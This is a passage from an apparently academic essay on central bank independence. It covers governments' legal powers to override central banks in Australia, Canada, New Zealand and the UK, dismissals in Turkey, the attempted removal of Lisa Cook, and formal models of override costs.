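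Another substitute for verification is to restrict how soon the principal can use the clause again. Under World Trade Organization rules, a country that has used an escape clause to protect an industry must wait as long as that protection lasted before using one for the same industry again. Bagwell and Staiger find that such a restriction can raise the expected welfare of the governments that negotiate the agreement.

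The same restriction would work fairly well in the example. A principal that drops the rule this year cannot drop it next year, so it risks facing an extreme shock without the clause. For a patient principal, this risk is equivalent to a loss of about 1.6, well above the 0.55 it gains by dropping the rule in an ordinary year. It therefore saves the clause for emergencies, and the loss averages 3.01. A very impatient principal would care too little about next year for this to work. The restriction also does not remove Obstfeld's second equilibrium. If people expect the principal to use the clause whenever it can, it will do so, and the loss averages 4.20.

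### Limits that voters can override

In separate work on fiscal rules, Halac and Yared point out that a constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every shock, so a government with present bias may need some discretion over spending. Coate and Milton (2019) study one way to provide that discretion, which is to set limits that voters can override.

Suppose a government needs voters' approval to raise public spending above a limit of 10. Voters want spending of 10 in an ordinary year and 14 in an emergency, and they dislike overspending and underspending equally. The government always wants 3 more than they do. In an ordinary year, voters reject any request to exceed the limit. In an emergency, refusing the government's proposal would leave spending at 10, which is 4 too low, so they accept anything up to 18. The government proposes the 17 it wants, and voters approve it.

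The vote thus prevents false alarms but lets the government exploit real emergencies. This resembles accommodation in Lohmann's model, where the delegate also moves first. Raising the limit to 12 would reduce spending in an emergency to 16, because voters would have a better alternative to the government's proposal. But the government would spend 12 in ordinary years without a vote. Voters would do better if someone other than the government wrote the proposal, or if they could choose among several amounts.

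A vote is much less useful when voters share the government's temptation. In the inflation example, the government has the same aims as the public. Once people have set their wages, voters gain as much as the government from dropping the zero-inflation rule in an ordinary year, so they would approve. Voters with present bias would also approve spending that they had earlier wanted to prevent. Holding the vote well before the money is spent would reduce this bias, but an emergency may not leave time for this.

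### Four judges compared

In the example, suppose the principal must keep inflation at zero unless a judge declares an emergency. If the judge declares one, the principal can set inflation as it likes at no other cost.

| Judge | Likely error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | Declares an emergency every year | 3.80 |
| A delegate with b above 2 | Never accepts that there is one | 4.60 |
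| An outside verifier, wrong one time in ten | Some false alarms and some missed emergencies | 3.08 |
| Voters who share the principal's aims | Approve every request | 3.80 |

A central bank has the expert staff and good data to judge whether an emergency is real, but it would judge by its own aims. In the example, its verdict does not depend on the size of the shock. A delegate with b above 2 would always refuse, because it dislikes the extra inflation more than it values the extra output, while one with b below 2 would always agree. Real central banks are surely less extreme, and many would recognise a disaster. But a strict one will tend to miss emergencies, and it may also conceal them if it knows more than the government.

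An outside verifier has no stake in the decision, but it probably knows less than either the government or the central bank. It is likely to judge familiar kinds of crisis better than new ones, and it may take too long. The run on the pound in 1992, for example, would have left little time for an inquiry. If the government appoints the verifier, it could choose a friendly one and in effect decide for itself whether the emergency is real.

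Voters are harder to capture, and they can stop a government that wants more than they do. Their mistakes depend on what they notice and whom they trust. The American survey of 2024 suggests that many would be more willing to accept a claim of emergency from their own party than from the other.

In the example, missing one emergency is about as harmful as thirty false alarms, because an extreme shock does so much damage under a zero-inflation rule. A judge who is sometimes wrong should therefore lean toward declaring an emergency. The ratio depends on the strength of the temptation, and falls to about thirteen if k rises from 1 to 1.5. It holds only while false alarms are fairly rare. A judge who approved every request would do as much harm as one who missed slightly more than half of all emergencies.

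A fallible verifier works better when asking for a ruling carries a small cost. If the principal loses 0.07 each time it asks, it no longer gains by asking in an ordinary year, because the chance of a mistaken approval is only one in ten. This eliminates the false alarms and lowers the loss from 3.08 to 3.03. In the example, a cost of 0.07 is enough to protect the escape clause from self-fulfilling expectations if the verifier is right nine times out of ten, whereas a clause without a verifier needs a cost of about 2.

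## Override powers in central bank law

Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have each given their government a legal power to overrule the central bank on monetary policy. These laws mostly let the government decide when an override is justified, and rely on publicity, time limits or a vote to discourage it from using the power. No government has formally used any of the four powers, so the only evidence about the consequences for a government comes from the wording of the laws and from disputes that ended without an override.

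### The dispute behind Australia's power

In 1931 Australia's Treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted to spend more to fight the Depression, but the chairman of the Commonwealth Bank, then the country's central bank, refused to lend the government the money. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on a much later reform, James Scullin's Labor government had no recourse. Theodore tried to get around the bank with a bill to issue £18 million in notes without the usual gold backing, but the Senate, where Labor had no majority, rejected it. In the terms of the example, there was an extreme shock, the delegate would not give way, and the government could not bear the override cost.

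CPSA's *Section 11 keeps the Reserve Bank's economic wizardry in check*, an article by an advocacy group, traces the override power to 1945, when Ben Chifley's Labor government gave itself the right to overrule the central bank. Robert Menzies's Liberal government kept the power when it set up the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1959.

The Menzies government kept the override power, even though the Liberals presented their law as a defence of free enterprise against policies like Chifley's 1947 attempt to nationalise the private banks (Morris 2025, *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*). Senator William Spooner told the Senate that the government had to keep the right to disagree with the Bank, provided that it brought the disagreement before Parliament. An override that had to happen in public was acceptable both to Labor, which feared bankers, and to the Liberals, who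 feared Labor.

### From disagreement to order

The power is in section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act. In the version in force since March 2025, which is the Federal Register of Legislation's *Reserve Bank Act 1959* (2025), the procedure runs as follows:

1. The government and one of the Bank's boards disagree about whether a policy is to the greatest advantage of the Australian people. The Treasurer and the board must try to reach agreement.
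2. If they fail, the board must immediately give the Treasurer a written statement on the matter.
3. The Treasurer may then make a recommendation to the Governor-General, the monarch's representative, who acts on the advice of ministers and may issue an order that determines the Bank's policy.
4. The Treasurer informs the board of the new policy. At the same time, the Treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for it.
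5. The board must carry out the policy, and must continue to do so for as long as the order is in operation if the order requires this.
6. Within 15 sitting days, the Treasurer must present three papers to each house of Parliament: the order, a statement by the government and a copy of the board's statement.

The board writes its statement before the government makes an order, and the government cannot withhold the statement from Parliament. The opposition would therefore receive a case against the override written by the country's leading experts on monetary policy. The Treasurer also needs the support of other ministers, which Morris calls an additional safeguard.

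Accepting responsibility may be the most politically damaging step. A government normally benefits from having someone else to blame for high interest rates, and Morris notes that Australian politicians encourage people to blame the Bank by stressing its independence. After an order, the government would take the blame for every later rise in inflation, including any it did not cause.

However, section 11 does not require an emergency, sets no time limit on an order and gives Parliament no vote. Publication can also take several months, because the deadline is 15 sitting days and the Australian Parliament usually sits for fewer than 80 days a year. People would still notice a sudden change in interest rates before then. Most of the cost is therefore an audience cost, which depends on whether voters and investors object to what they read.

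### The attempt to repeal it

An independent review of the Reserve Bank recommended in 2023 that the government give up its power to override monetary policy. No government had used the power, but the reviewers feared that one might some day use it, or threaten to, in a way that undermined the Bank. According to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Introduction*, the reviewers also said that inflation had been higher and economic performance worse in countries where governments had intervened in monetary policy. The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, accepted the recommendation, and his bill of November 2023 would have removed the power.

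Gordon de Brouwer, one of the reviewers, told the Senate committee that similar countries had no comparable power. He also thought that Parliament, not the executive, should have the last word, and that repeated confrontation between ministers and the central bank was unhealthy. Parliament could still overrule the Bank by passing a law.

Several people with long experience of the power wanted to keep it. The Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report*, by two opposition senators, relies heavily on evidence from Ian Macfarlane, governor of the Bank from 1996 to 2006. He thought section 11 would be valuable in the kind of serious conflict that arises once or twice a century. The procedure was too demanding to use in lesser disputes, so it also protected the Bank's monthly decisions from interference. He expected that without section 11, a government in a crisis would rush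 through a new law or get what it wanted by some informal and inferior means.

Peter Costello, Treasurer for most of the same period, added that a law passed in those circumstances might lack the present restrictions, such as the duty to table both sides' reasons. He said he had never heard anyone at an international meeting question the Bank's independence because of section 11. The current governor, Michele Bullock, said she was agnostic about the section but was not sure how a disagreement would be resolved without it.

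Repeal would have changed c from the cost of issuing a public order to the cost of passing a law. A government with a majority in both houses could have passed one quickly and on its own terms. A government without a Senate majority might have failed even in a disaster, as Theodore did. The cost would then have depended on the balance of parties in the Senate, which is unrelated to the size of the shock. Opposition parties might cooperate in an obvious emergency, but they did not do so in the Depression.

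The reviewers had a better argument about threats. The threat that makes Lohmann's delegate give way is useful only if c, the cost of an override, is high enough that the threat is not credible in ordinary years. Macfarlane believed c was that high. The reviewers did not really dispute this, and agreed that the Bank was already independent in practice, but they warned that the convention of leaving it alone might not last. Neither side had direct evidence, since nobody had ever observed the cost of an override.

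Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, made a different case for section 11. He told the Parliament of Australia that without an open procedure, ministers might pressure board members in private. But ministers can do that with section 11 too. The papers go to Parliament only after an order, so if the Bank gives in to a private threat, the public may never know.

For some opponents of repeal, the main issue was democracy. An official inquiry in 1981 had rejected full independence because it would replace political discretion with bureaucratic discretion. Raising interest rates to lower inflation can put people out of work, and Morris argues that it also shifts wealth from labour to capital, so elected politicians should have the final say. Lohmann's model leaves out this concern because the principal's objective depends only on inflation and output, not on who chose them.

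### What the 2024 Act kept

The bill did not have enough support in the Senate. Chalmers then offered the opposition a compromise in which the override would stay but apply only in "emergency circumstances and not just differences of opinion" (Johnston 2024, *Door opens for long-delayed Reserve Bank reforms*). The opposition still refused to support the bill because it feared that the government would fill the Bank's new interest-rate board with its own supporters.

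The Greens wanted the power for a different reason, which was to lower interest rates. Their *Chalmers must act now to bring down interest rates* (2024), published on 10 September, urged the Treasurer to use his powers to help borrowers and renters. Later that month the party said it would block the bill until rates fell. InDaily's *Labor rejects demand to force RBA interest rate cut* (2024) quotes the finance minister, Katy Gallagher, calling the demand "just crazy". The Greens eventually voted for the reforms in return for keeping the override and a separate power over bank lending. Johnston's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* reports that the government did not agree to force a rate cut.

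As passed, the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) repeals only the first subsection of section 11, a duty to keep the government informed, and moves that duty to a new section. The other six subsections are identical to those in the earlier version, in AustLII's *Differences of opinion with Government on questions of policy*. The Act omits the emergency condition that Chalmers offered, so an ordinary difference of opinion is still enough to use the override power. At the end of December 2025, the Federal Register of Legislation still listed the March 2025 version of the Reserve Bank Act as the latest.

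The Act also states for the first time that members of the interest-rate board have complete discretion and do not take direction from the government. This provision begins "Subject to this Act", so an order under section 11 would prevail over it. Morris suspects that the new wording may be more symbolic than operative.

An emergency condition could have been an improvement if someone had applied it honestly. Suppose the law in the example prevented overrides in ordinary years and made them free after extreme shocks. With an extremely strict delegate, the expected loss would be 2.85, compared with 2.90 under the best costly override. But section 11 leaves the decision to the government. If the same ministers had also decided what counted as an emergency, the condition would have done little except give them a reason to exaggerate the severity of shocks.

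### Canada and the Coyne affair

Canada adopted its override after a dispute between the government and the central bank. James Coyne, governor of the Bank of Canada from 1955, kept money tight as unemployment rose and criticised the government's economic policy in public speeches. John Diefenbaker's government had no power to direct him. It was also awkward for the government to object, because its finance minister, Donald Fleming, had told Parliament that monetary policy was the Bank's responsibility, not the government's.

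At the end of May 1961, with about seven months left in Coyne's term, Fleming asked him to resign. Coyne refused and took the dispute to the press. The government then attacked him over an increase in his pension and introduced a bill declaring his office vacant. The House of Commons passed the bill, but the Senate, which the opposition Liberals controlled, gave Coyne a hearing and then rejected the bill. Coyne had defended his reputation, and he resigned the same day in July.

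The government got rid of Coyne but suffered weeks of damaging publicity, and it still had no procedure for the next disagreement. This supports Macfarlane's prediction that something worse would replace section 11. It also supports his opponents' belief that a government without an override can still get its way if it wants to badly enough.

Coyne's successor, Louis Rasminsky, set out his terms before he took office. The Bank would be responsible for monetary policy from day to day, but a government that disapproved had the right and duty to direct it. A governor who could not in good conscience carry out the government's policy should resign. A royal commission supported a formal directive power in 1964, and Parliament added one to the Bank of Canada Act in 1967.

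Under section 14 of the Bank of Canada Act, the finance minister must first consult the governor. If they still disagree, the minister may, with the cabinet's approval, give the governor a written directive "in specific terms and applicable for a specified period". The government must publish the directive immediately in the official gazette and put it before Parliament within 15 days or, if Parliament is not sitting, soon after it next sits.

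Because a directive must be specific, the minister cannot ask vaguely for easier money and leave the Bank to take the blame for the details. Rasminsky's view that a governor might have to resign over a directive is a further deterrent, since investors would probably find the resignation more alarming than the directive itself.

### New Zealand and the United Kingdom

New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 gave the Bank one objective, stable prices, and let the government override it. On the finance minister's advice, the Governor-General could direct the Bank to pursue a different economic objective for up to 12 months, and could renew the direction. The Bank still chose the interest rate, so the government could not order a cut before an election. It could only replace the objective of stable prices, and it had to do so publicly. The 2021 Act that replaced this law appears to keep the override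 power.

In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England Act 1998 made the Bank responsible for interest rates, but section 19 gave the Treasury a reserve power. After consulting the governor, the Treasury may direct the Bank on monetary policy if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The direction takes effect immediately but lapses after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both houses approve it. Even if approved, it ends after three months. The Bank's usual monetary policy objectives do not apply while the direction is in force.

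| | Australia | Canada | New Zealand (1989 Act) | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any unresolved difference over policy | Any unresolved difference over policy | None specified | Public interest and extreme economic circumstances |
| What the government sets | The Bank's policy | Monetary policy, in specific terms | The economic objective | Monetary policy |
| Publicity | Order and both sides' statements to Parliament within 15 sitting days | Immediate publication, then to Parliament | Public order, presented to Parliament | Order presented to Parliament |
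| Duration | No fixed limit | A stated period, with no maximum | Up to 12 months, renewable | Three months at most |
| Parliamentary approval | No vote required | No vote required | No vote required | Both houses within 28 days |
| Formal use | None | None | None | None |

These laws weaken the reviewers' claim that comparable countries have no such power. Luke Yeaman, an Australian Treasury official, gave the Parliament of Australia a list of comparable countries without the power: Japan, New Zealand, Sweden, the United States and the European Union. He seems to have been wrong about New Zealand, and he left out Canada and the United Kingdom, whose institutions are among the most similar to Australia's.

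### How each feature changes the cost

The British condition raises the cost of an override in ordinary years, because ministers would have to claim in public that circumstances were extreme, and few people would believe them. In a real crisis the claim would be easy to defend. This pattern works best in the model, but the announcement could also frighten investors who had not realised how bad things were, which would raise the cost when the government most needed to act.

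A parliamentary vote adds a check that does not depend on how carefully voters follow monetary policy. British governments usually control the House of Commons but rarely have a majority in the House of Lords, so they cannot count on approval by both houses. The direction takes effect before the vote, so the government can still respond to a crisis within hours. This avoids the delay that is the main drawback of asking an outside verifier first.

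A time limit can make a single override politically easier, because a known end date makes it less alarming. It can also make an override harder to prolong, because the government has to renew the order and face the publicity again, or in Britain make a fresh order and win another vote.

In the model, short overrides also do less harm. If people know when they set their wages that the government will control policy for the coming year, they expect the discretionary rate of inflation. In the example, this raises the expected loss for that year from 2.99 to 3.80, whether or not there is a shock. An override that outlasts the current round of wage agreements therefore brings back the inflation bias. Three months is short enough to avoid most of this, but 12 months may not be. An Australian order with no end date could do the most harm, although this may also make governments more reluctant to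 issue one.

Publicity matters most where the law requires little else, as in India. The Indian government can give the central bank directions in the public interest after consulting the governor. Dhasmana reports in *Did it or didn't it?* that in 2018, when people suspected the government had begun to use this power, the finance ministry would not confirm or deny it. Voters cannot punish an override if they don't know whether it has happened. Secrecy therefore removes much of the deterrent that Australian and Canadian law creates, though not all of it, because the uncertainty may still unsettle investors.

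### Disputes that stopped short of an order

In at least three serious disagreements in Australian history, someone considered or threatened an override. The first was in 1960, when, according to *Treasurer must wield power, rein in the RBA*, an opinion column in Pearls and Irritations, the governor, H. C. Coombs, wanted to raise interest rates to restrain inflation and the Treasurer, Harold Holt, refused to let him. The column treats this as the only time a Treasurer has used the power, but the Senate committee states that no government ever has.

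The two accounts are probably compatible. Morris notes that, under the Banking Act, the Bank sets interest rates with the Treasurer's approval, so Holt could block an increase without an order. The Bank itself considered using the dispute resolution procedure. A formal statement from the board would have put pressure on Holt to give way or to overrule the Bank openly. So an override procedure can also benefit the delegate, if it forces a principal who could otherwise interfere quietly to do so in public.

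In 1982 John Howard, then Treasurer, wanted the Bank to release some of the deposits that commercial banks had to keep with it, on condition that they lent the money to home buyers. (Morris calls Howard prime minister, but he became prime minister only in 1996.) The departing governor, Harold Knight, warned that a formal request would start a "civil war" between the Bank and the government. Howard announced the request anyway. The new governor, Robert Johnston, suggested other ways to help home buyers, but the Bank gave in after Howard asked whether it was refusing and raised the possibility of an override.

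This is the clearest case of accommodation in the Australian record, but it does not match the model very well. Help for home buyers looks more like an ordinary political temptation than a response to an extreme shock. The Bank also seems to have conceded what Howard asked for, whereas Lohmann's delegate concedes only enough to make an override not worth its cost. Either the Bank thought c was very low, or it did not think the matter worth a fight. The dispute was also about the direction of lending, not interest rates, on which the Bank might have resisted more strongly.

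Paul Keating, a later Labor Treasurer and prime minister, has said that he threatened an override to make the Bank raise interest rates, and that the threat worked. Similarly, after a large favourable shock in the model, output is far above its target and the principal wants tighter policy, and so lower inflation, than the delegate would choose. The main evidence for the threat is Keating's own account, and he had an obvious interest in appearing tough on inflation.

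### What non-use can show

Nobody had used section 11, and the reviewers treated this as a reason to repeal it. Macfarlane replied that senior officials had often discussed the power and that it was "definitely on people's minds". A long period without overrides could mean that the Bank gives way before the government uses the power, that the consequences of using it deter governments, or that serious conflicts are rare. Non-use alone is weak evidence. If a serious conflict arises on average once a century, the chance of seeing none between 1959 and 2024 is about 52 percent, and with two per century it is still 27 percent.

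The 65-year record without an override is evidence against the combination of a low cost and a Bank that never gives way. In that case, the government in the example would override the Bank about one year in ten, and the chance of 65 years without an override would be about one in a thousand. If the Bank instead accommodates the government but is unsure of c, an override happens about once in forty years, and the chance of none in 65 years is 19 percent.

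Combining the four countries' records gives nearly 190 years without a formal override. If each year were independent, the chance of seeing no override would be 15 percent if each country averaged one serious conflict per century, and 2 percent if it averaged two. But recessions and financial crises often hit all four countries at once, so the combined record is much weaker evidence than 190 independent years would be.

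Records of what each side wanted before a decision would be better evidence. If the Bank is accommodating, its private forecasts and draft decisions should move toward the government's wishes when ministers object, and should move further after a larger shock. If the cost of an override is prohibitive, there should be cases where ministers wanted one, the Bank refused to move, and ministers still held back. If the two sides rarely disagree, board minutes and cabinet papers should show them reaching similar conclusions independently.

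The best-documented disputes suggest accommodation, since Howard got what he wanted by raising the possibility of an override and Keating says he did too. But people remembered these disputes because something happened, and memoirs are less likely to mention disagreements in which a Treasurer quietly gave up. The record may therefore understate how often the cost of an override deterred a government. Costello's evidence also suggests this. He told the Parliament of Australia that a government could use such a difficult power only in extreme circumstances, though he did not describe a time when he had wanted to use it.

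Rarity of conflict is the more convincing explanation for why governments did not use override powers in the major crises of this century. The Bank of England cut its main interest rate to 0.5 percent by March 2009 and to 0.1 percent in March 2020, and bought government bonds on a very large scale. A British government could hardly have asked for much more. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank acted similarly, although no government has a comparable power to direct them, so the threat of an override probably did not cause central banks to respond as they did.

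During the inflation of 2022 and 2023, a government might have wanted lower rates than its central bank did. Official rates peaked at 5.5 percent in New Zealand, 5.25 percent in the United Kingdom, 5 percent in Canada, 4.35 percent in Australia and 5.5 percent in the United States (the top of the Federal Reserve's target range). The central banks subject to a formal override therefore did not consistently have lower peak rates than the Federal Reserve, which is not subject to one. This comparison is crude because inflation and mortgage markets differed between countries, but if override powers strongly affected rates in ordinary times, the effect should be easier to see.

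Governments in some of these countries can also change policy more easily, by changing the inflation target. The British Treasury sets the Bank of England's target. In New Zealand, the 1996 coalition agreement led to a target of 0 to 3 percent instead of 0 to 2 percent, without any use of the override. Changing the target is public and usually affects policy only gradually, so it is a poor substitute for an override in an emergency. But for a government that only wants a little more inflation, changing the target is less provocative than issuing a formal order, which may be one more reason no government has issued one.

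Australia's failed reform offers a possible test of whether the override power makes the Bank give way to the government. From April 2023 until late 2024, the Bank had some reason to expect that the override would disappear. If it had been giving way because of section 11, it should have become less responsive to the government then, and more responsive again once the power was safe. The Bank did cut rates in February 2025, three months after Parliament kept the override and shortly before an election, but inflation had also fallen. To tell whether the override or lower inflation explains the cut, a researcher would need the Bank's internal forecasts and a record of what ministers asked for.

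## Dismissal and pressure as substitutes for an override

A government that finds a formal override too costly has other ways to change monetary policy. It can dismiss the central banker, wait for the term to end and appoint someone more agreeable, or threaten either in private. The effective override cost is the lowest cost among all these routes, so a law that sets the cost of an open override at 2 gives little protection if dismissal costs 0.1.

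### What a dismissal gains

Unlike an override, which changes one decision, a dismissal changes who makes all the later ones. Suppose the delegate in the example has b = 2, an override costs 0.24, and the principal can replace the delegate mid-year, at no cost, with someone who obeys. In an ordinary year the principal gains about 0.24 by doing so, because people have already set their wages. But the next year they expect the discretionary rate of inflation, and the expected loss rises from 2.99 to 3.80. Even if the delegate's independence returns a year later, the principal gains overall only if it gives next year's losses less than about 29 percent of the weight it gives this year's.

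A patient principal would therefore leave the delegate alone in ordinary years even without a law against dismissal. If the delegate refused to give way after a shock of +6, dismissal would gain 6.8, enough to offset about eight years of discretion. The prospect of losing the delegate therefore deters a patient principal about as much as it should. Unfortunately, impatient principals, such as a government a few months from an election, need a delegate most.

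A dismissal is also less precise than an override because the new delegate may not obey, as happened in Turkey and the United States.

### Turkey's three dismissals

In July 2018 Turkey moved to an executive presidency, which gave President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan the power to appoint the central bank's governor by decree. Erdoğan believes that high interest rates cause inflation, the reverse of the usual view. He removed three governors in less than two years.

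| Dismissal | Policy rate before | Policy rate afterwards | Lira on the first trading day | Annual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya, 6 July 2019 | 24 percent | 12 percent by December 2019 | Down about 2 percent | 15.7 percent in June 2019, 11.8 in December |
| Murat Uysal, 7 November 2020 | 10.25 percent | 19 percent by March 2021 | Up about 5 percent | 11.9 percent in October 2020, 16.2 in March 2021 |
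| Naci Ağbal, 20 March 2021 | 19 percent | 14 percent by December 2021 | Down as much as 15 percent, then about 8 | 16.2 percent in March 2021, 36.1 in December |

Erdoğan said openly that he removed Çetinkaya because he would not cut rates. Uysal cut them, the lira fell by about 30 percent in ten months, and Erdoğan replaced him with Ağbal, who raised rates sharply. Two days after Ağbal's last increase, Erdoğan dismissed him as well. The next governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, waited until September 2021 and then cut rates while inflation was rising. The lira lost about 44 percent of its value against the dollar that year, and inflation peaked at 85.5 percent in October 2022.

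The dismissals did not cause all of this. Inflation fell in 2019 partly because the currency crisis of 2018 had dropped out of the annual comparison. The pandemic then cut off tourism income, and Turkey imports most of its energy, which became much more expensive in 2021 and 2022. But the euro area also imports energy, and its inflation peaked at 10.6 percent. Most of the difference must come from within Turkey, and cutting rates as inflation rose is the obvious candidate. The dismissals' own contribution is harder to judge, since a president with these views might have got the same cuts without dismissing anyone, from a governor who feared him.

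Investors punished the dismissal of Ağbal within hours, as Lohmann's theory of audience costs would predict, but this did not stop Erdoğan. The fall in the lira hurt everyone who earned or saved in it, but it would hurt him only if voters blamed him. The economy grew by about 11 percent in 2021, in line with the early growth that Bolhuis and colleagues found after political interference, and he won re-election in May 2023. The country therefore bore a high cost and Erdoğan a low one, a difference that Lohmann's model cannot represent because its cost, c, is a single number. After the election Erdoğan appointed new officials, who raised the policy rate from 8.5 to 50 percent by March 2024.

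### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

An American president cannot order the Federal Reserve to change interest rates. Members of its Board of Governors serve 14-year terms unless the president removes them "for cause", which no president had tried to do until August 2025. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court describes how that attempt began. On 20 August the head of the federal housing agency published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a governor since 2022, of claiming two homes at once as her main residence in mortgage documents from 2021. Less than half an hour later, President Donald Trump called on her to resign. On 25 August he sent her a letter of dismissal.

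Cook denied the accusation and sued. She called the accusation a pretext for removing her over monetary policy, according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026). On 9 September a district court ordered that she stay in office during the case, holding that "cause" covers only conduct in office and that she should have had notice and a hearing. An appeals court left the order in force, and the Supreme Court did the same on 29 June 2026 by five votes to four.

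The government argued that no court could review the president's finding of cause, that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness was enough, and that a court could award back pay but not keep a governor in office. The Supreme Court rejected all three arguments because any one of them would in effect have let the president remove governors at will. It also rejected Cook's view that only misconduct in office, or ineligibility for the post, could count as cause. It required a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it bears on a governor's duties. Both sides accepted that a disagreement over policy is not cause.

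The Court decided the case on procedure. Before a dismissal, a governor must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, but a trial is not required. The Court did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong or whether any wrongdoing would be cause for removal, and it allowed the president to try again.

In October, President Trump renewed his bid to fire the Fed's Lisa Cook. He directed a committee to hold a closed hearing and report whether there was cause, in the White House's *Establishment of a Committee of Inquiry to Investigate Allegations of False Statements* (2026), according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. The committee's three members are his chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose. The president, as principal, is in effect judging his own claim again, although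 a court can now review the verdict.

At the end of November 2026, Cook was still in office. The committee had moved its hearing to 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that both sides had asked the district court to pause the lawsuit. In letters quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), Cook's lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made and said Cook would not attend, while the White House reserved the right to hold her absence against her. CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* reports that her refusal was conditional.

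The ruling made dismissal harder, mainly by slowing it down. Fifteen months after the first letter, the president still had no vacancy to fill. In the example, the gain from a dismissal in an ordinary year depends on surprise, and a change that takes more than a year cannot surprise anyone. One dismissal would also change only one vote in twelve on the committee that sets interest rates. WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026) predicts that if the dismissal succeeded, Trump would try to remove other governors until he had named a majority.

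If governors can be removed only for cause, the cost of overruling one depends on whether someone can find a fault in the governor's past rather than on the size of the shock. A governor with irregularities in their mortgage records would be easier to remove in a quiet year than one with a clean record would be in a depression.

The protection is also narrow. On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held that presidents may dismiss the heads of most other independent agencies at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Federal Reserve is for now the only exception, and Congress could define "cause" more precisely or abolish the requirement. Justice Clarence Thomas would have either left the constitutional question undecided or struck down the protection.

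### Pressure short of removal

A minister who pressures a central banker leaves the decision with the banker, so the pressure works only if the banker fears what might come next. It lets the minister exploit the threat of the easiest route without facing the consequences of taking it. The banker may fear personal harm as well as a change in policy. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, over the cost of renovating its buildings. It dropped the case after a Republican senator threatened to block the nominee to succeed him, WDIY reports. Powell then stayed on as an ordinary governor when his term as chairman ended, so the pressure may have deprived the president of a vacancy to fill.

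In Lohmann's model, the delegate cares only about policy. Suppose it is unsure how costly a dismissal would be, and thinks the cost is probably 0.24 but might be as low as 0.1. In an ordinary year, a delegate with b = 2 keeps to its own choice as long as it puts the chance of the lower cost below about 12 percent. If dismissal would also cause it a personal loss of 1.5, on the same scale as its loss from bad policy, it starts to give way once that chance exceeds 3 percent. Threatening the delegate personally can therefore change policy even when a dismissal is very unlikely. The Supreme Court made the same point when it said that fear of a pretext would "surely weigh" on how a governor votes.

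*Threats to Central Bank Independence* (Bianchi, Gómez-Cram and colleagues, 2023) tests whether investors expected the Federal Reserve to give way to Trump's criticism during his first term. It compares the prices of interest-rate futures just before and just after tweets in which he criticised the Fed. These contracts pay out according to the future policy rate, so their prices show what rate investors expect. The short interval makes it unlikely that other news explains the change. The expected rate fell after the tweets, and it fell more for months further ahead. In an early version of the study, the average fall was about 0.003 percentage points per tweet, or about 0.1 percentage points in total.

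That is small compared with the 0.75 points by which the Federal Reserve cut rates in 2019. The method also misses any pressure that investors had already foreseen, so the true effect could be larger. Share prices rose after the tweets and long-term interest rates fell. Long-term rates should have risen if investors had feared a lasting loss of control over inflation, so they seem to have expected only somewhat easier money.

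Drechsel (2024), in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, found much larger effects over a longer period. He used archives to count personal contacts between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016, including 160 for Richard Nixon and six for Bill Clinton. Not every contact involves pressure, so Drechsel started with a clear case, Nixon's campaign in late 1971 to get the chairman, Arthur Burns, to loosen monetary policy before the 1972 election. He then used a statistical model to identify similar episodes and trace what followed.

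By one estimate, pressure half as strong as Nixon's, lasting six months, raised the price level by roughly 8 percent over the following years and did not raise output. It raised inflation expectations more than an ordinary cut in interest rates does. The estimate depends heavily on one president and one chairman, and on the assumption that other episodes worked the same way. But the theory of inflation bias also predicts that prices rise without any gain in output.

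Dziuda and Pflueger explain why the same politician may appoint a strict central banker and then press for lower rates. In their model, voters judge a government's competence by unemployment and choose between a known incumbent and an unknown challenger. A strict central banker keeps inflation down under a mediocre incumbent, but also makes the challenger riskier by doing less to cushion the economy if the challenger proves incompetent. Both effects help the incumbent, so a government that cares only about re-election wants a central banker even stricter than society needs.

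Before the election, however, that government gains from secretly raising inflation, because this lowers unemployment and makes the government look competent. Voters expect this and are not fooled, but a government that held back would look less competent than it was. In data from 20 developed countries between 1980 and 1998, a mandate for price stability that was one standard deviation stronger was associated with a 7.5 percentage point higher chance of re-election. Dziuda and Pflueger do not claim that this is causal. The central banker in their model serves until the end of the game, so the model explains pressure but leaves out dismissal.

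Dziuda and Pflueger give the example of Ronald Reagan, who publicly supported Paul Volcker while his team pressed Volcker not to raise rates before an election. They place this before the 1982 midterm elections, whereas Volcker's memoir describes such a meeting in 1984. By his account, the president's chief of staff gave him the order while Reagan sat in silence. Volcker had not been planning to raise rates, and he kept the conversation to himself. The public learned of it only decades later, so any count of known cases will miss some.

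### Telling accommodation from surrender

When a central bank gives way, it may be doing what Lohmann's model recommends, or it may be giving in to a temptation that its independence is meant to guard against. In the example, the first happens at an override cost of 0.24 and the second at 0.1. A researcher who looked only at crises could hardly tell the two cases apart, but in ordinary years inflation is 0.34 in the first and 0.58 in the second, with no gain in output from the higher rate.

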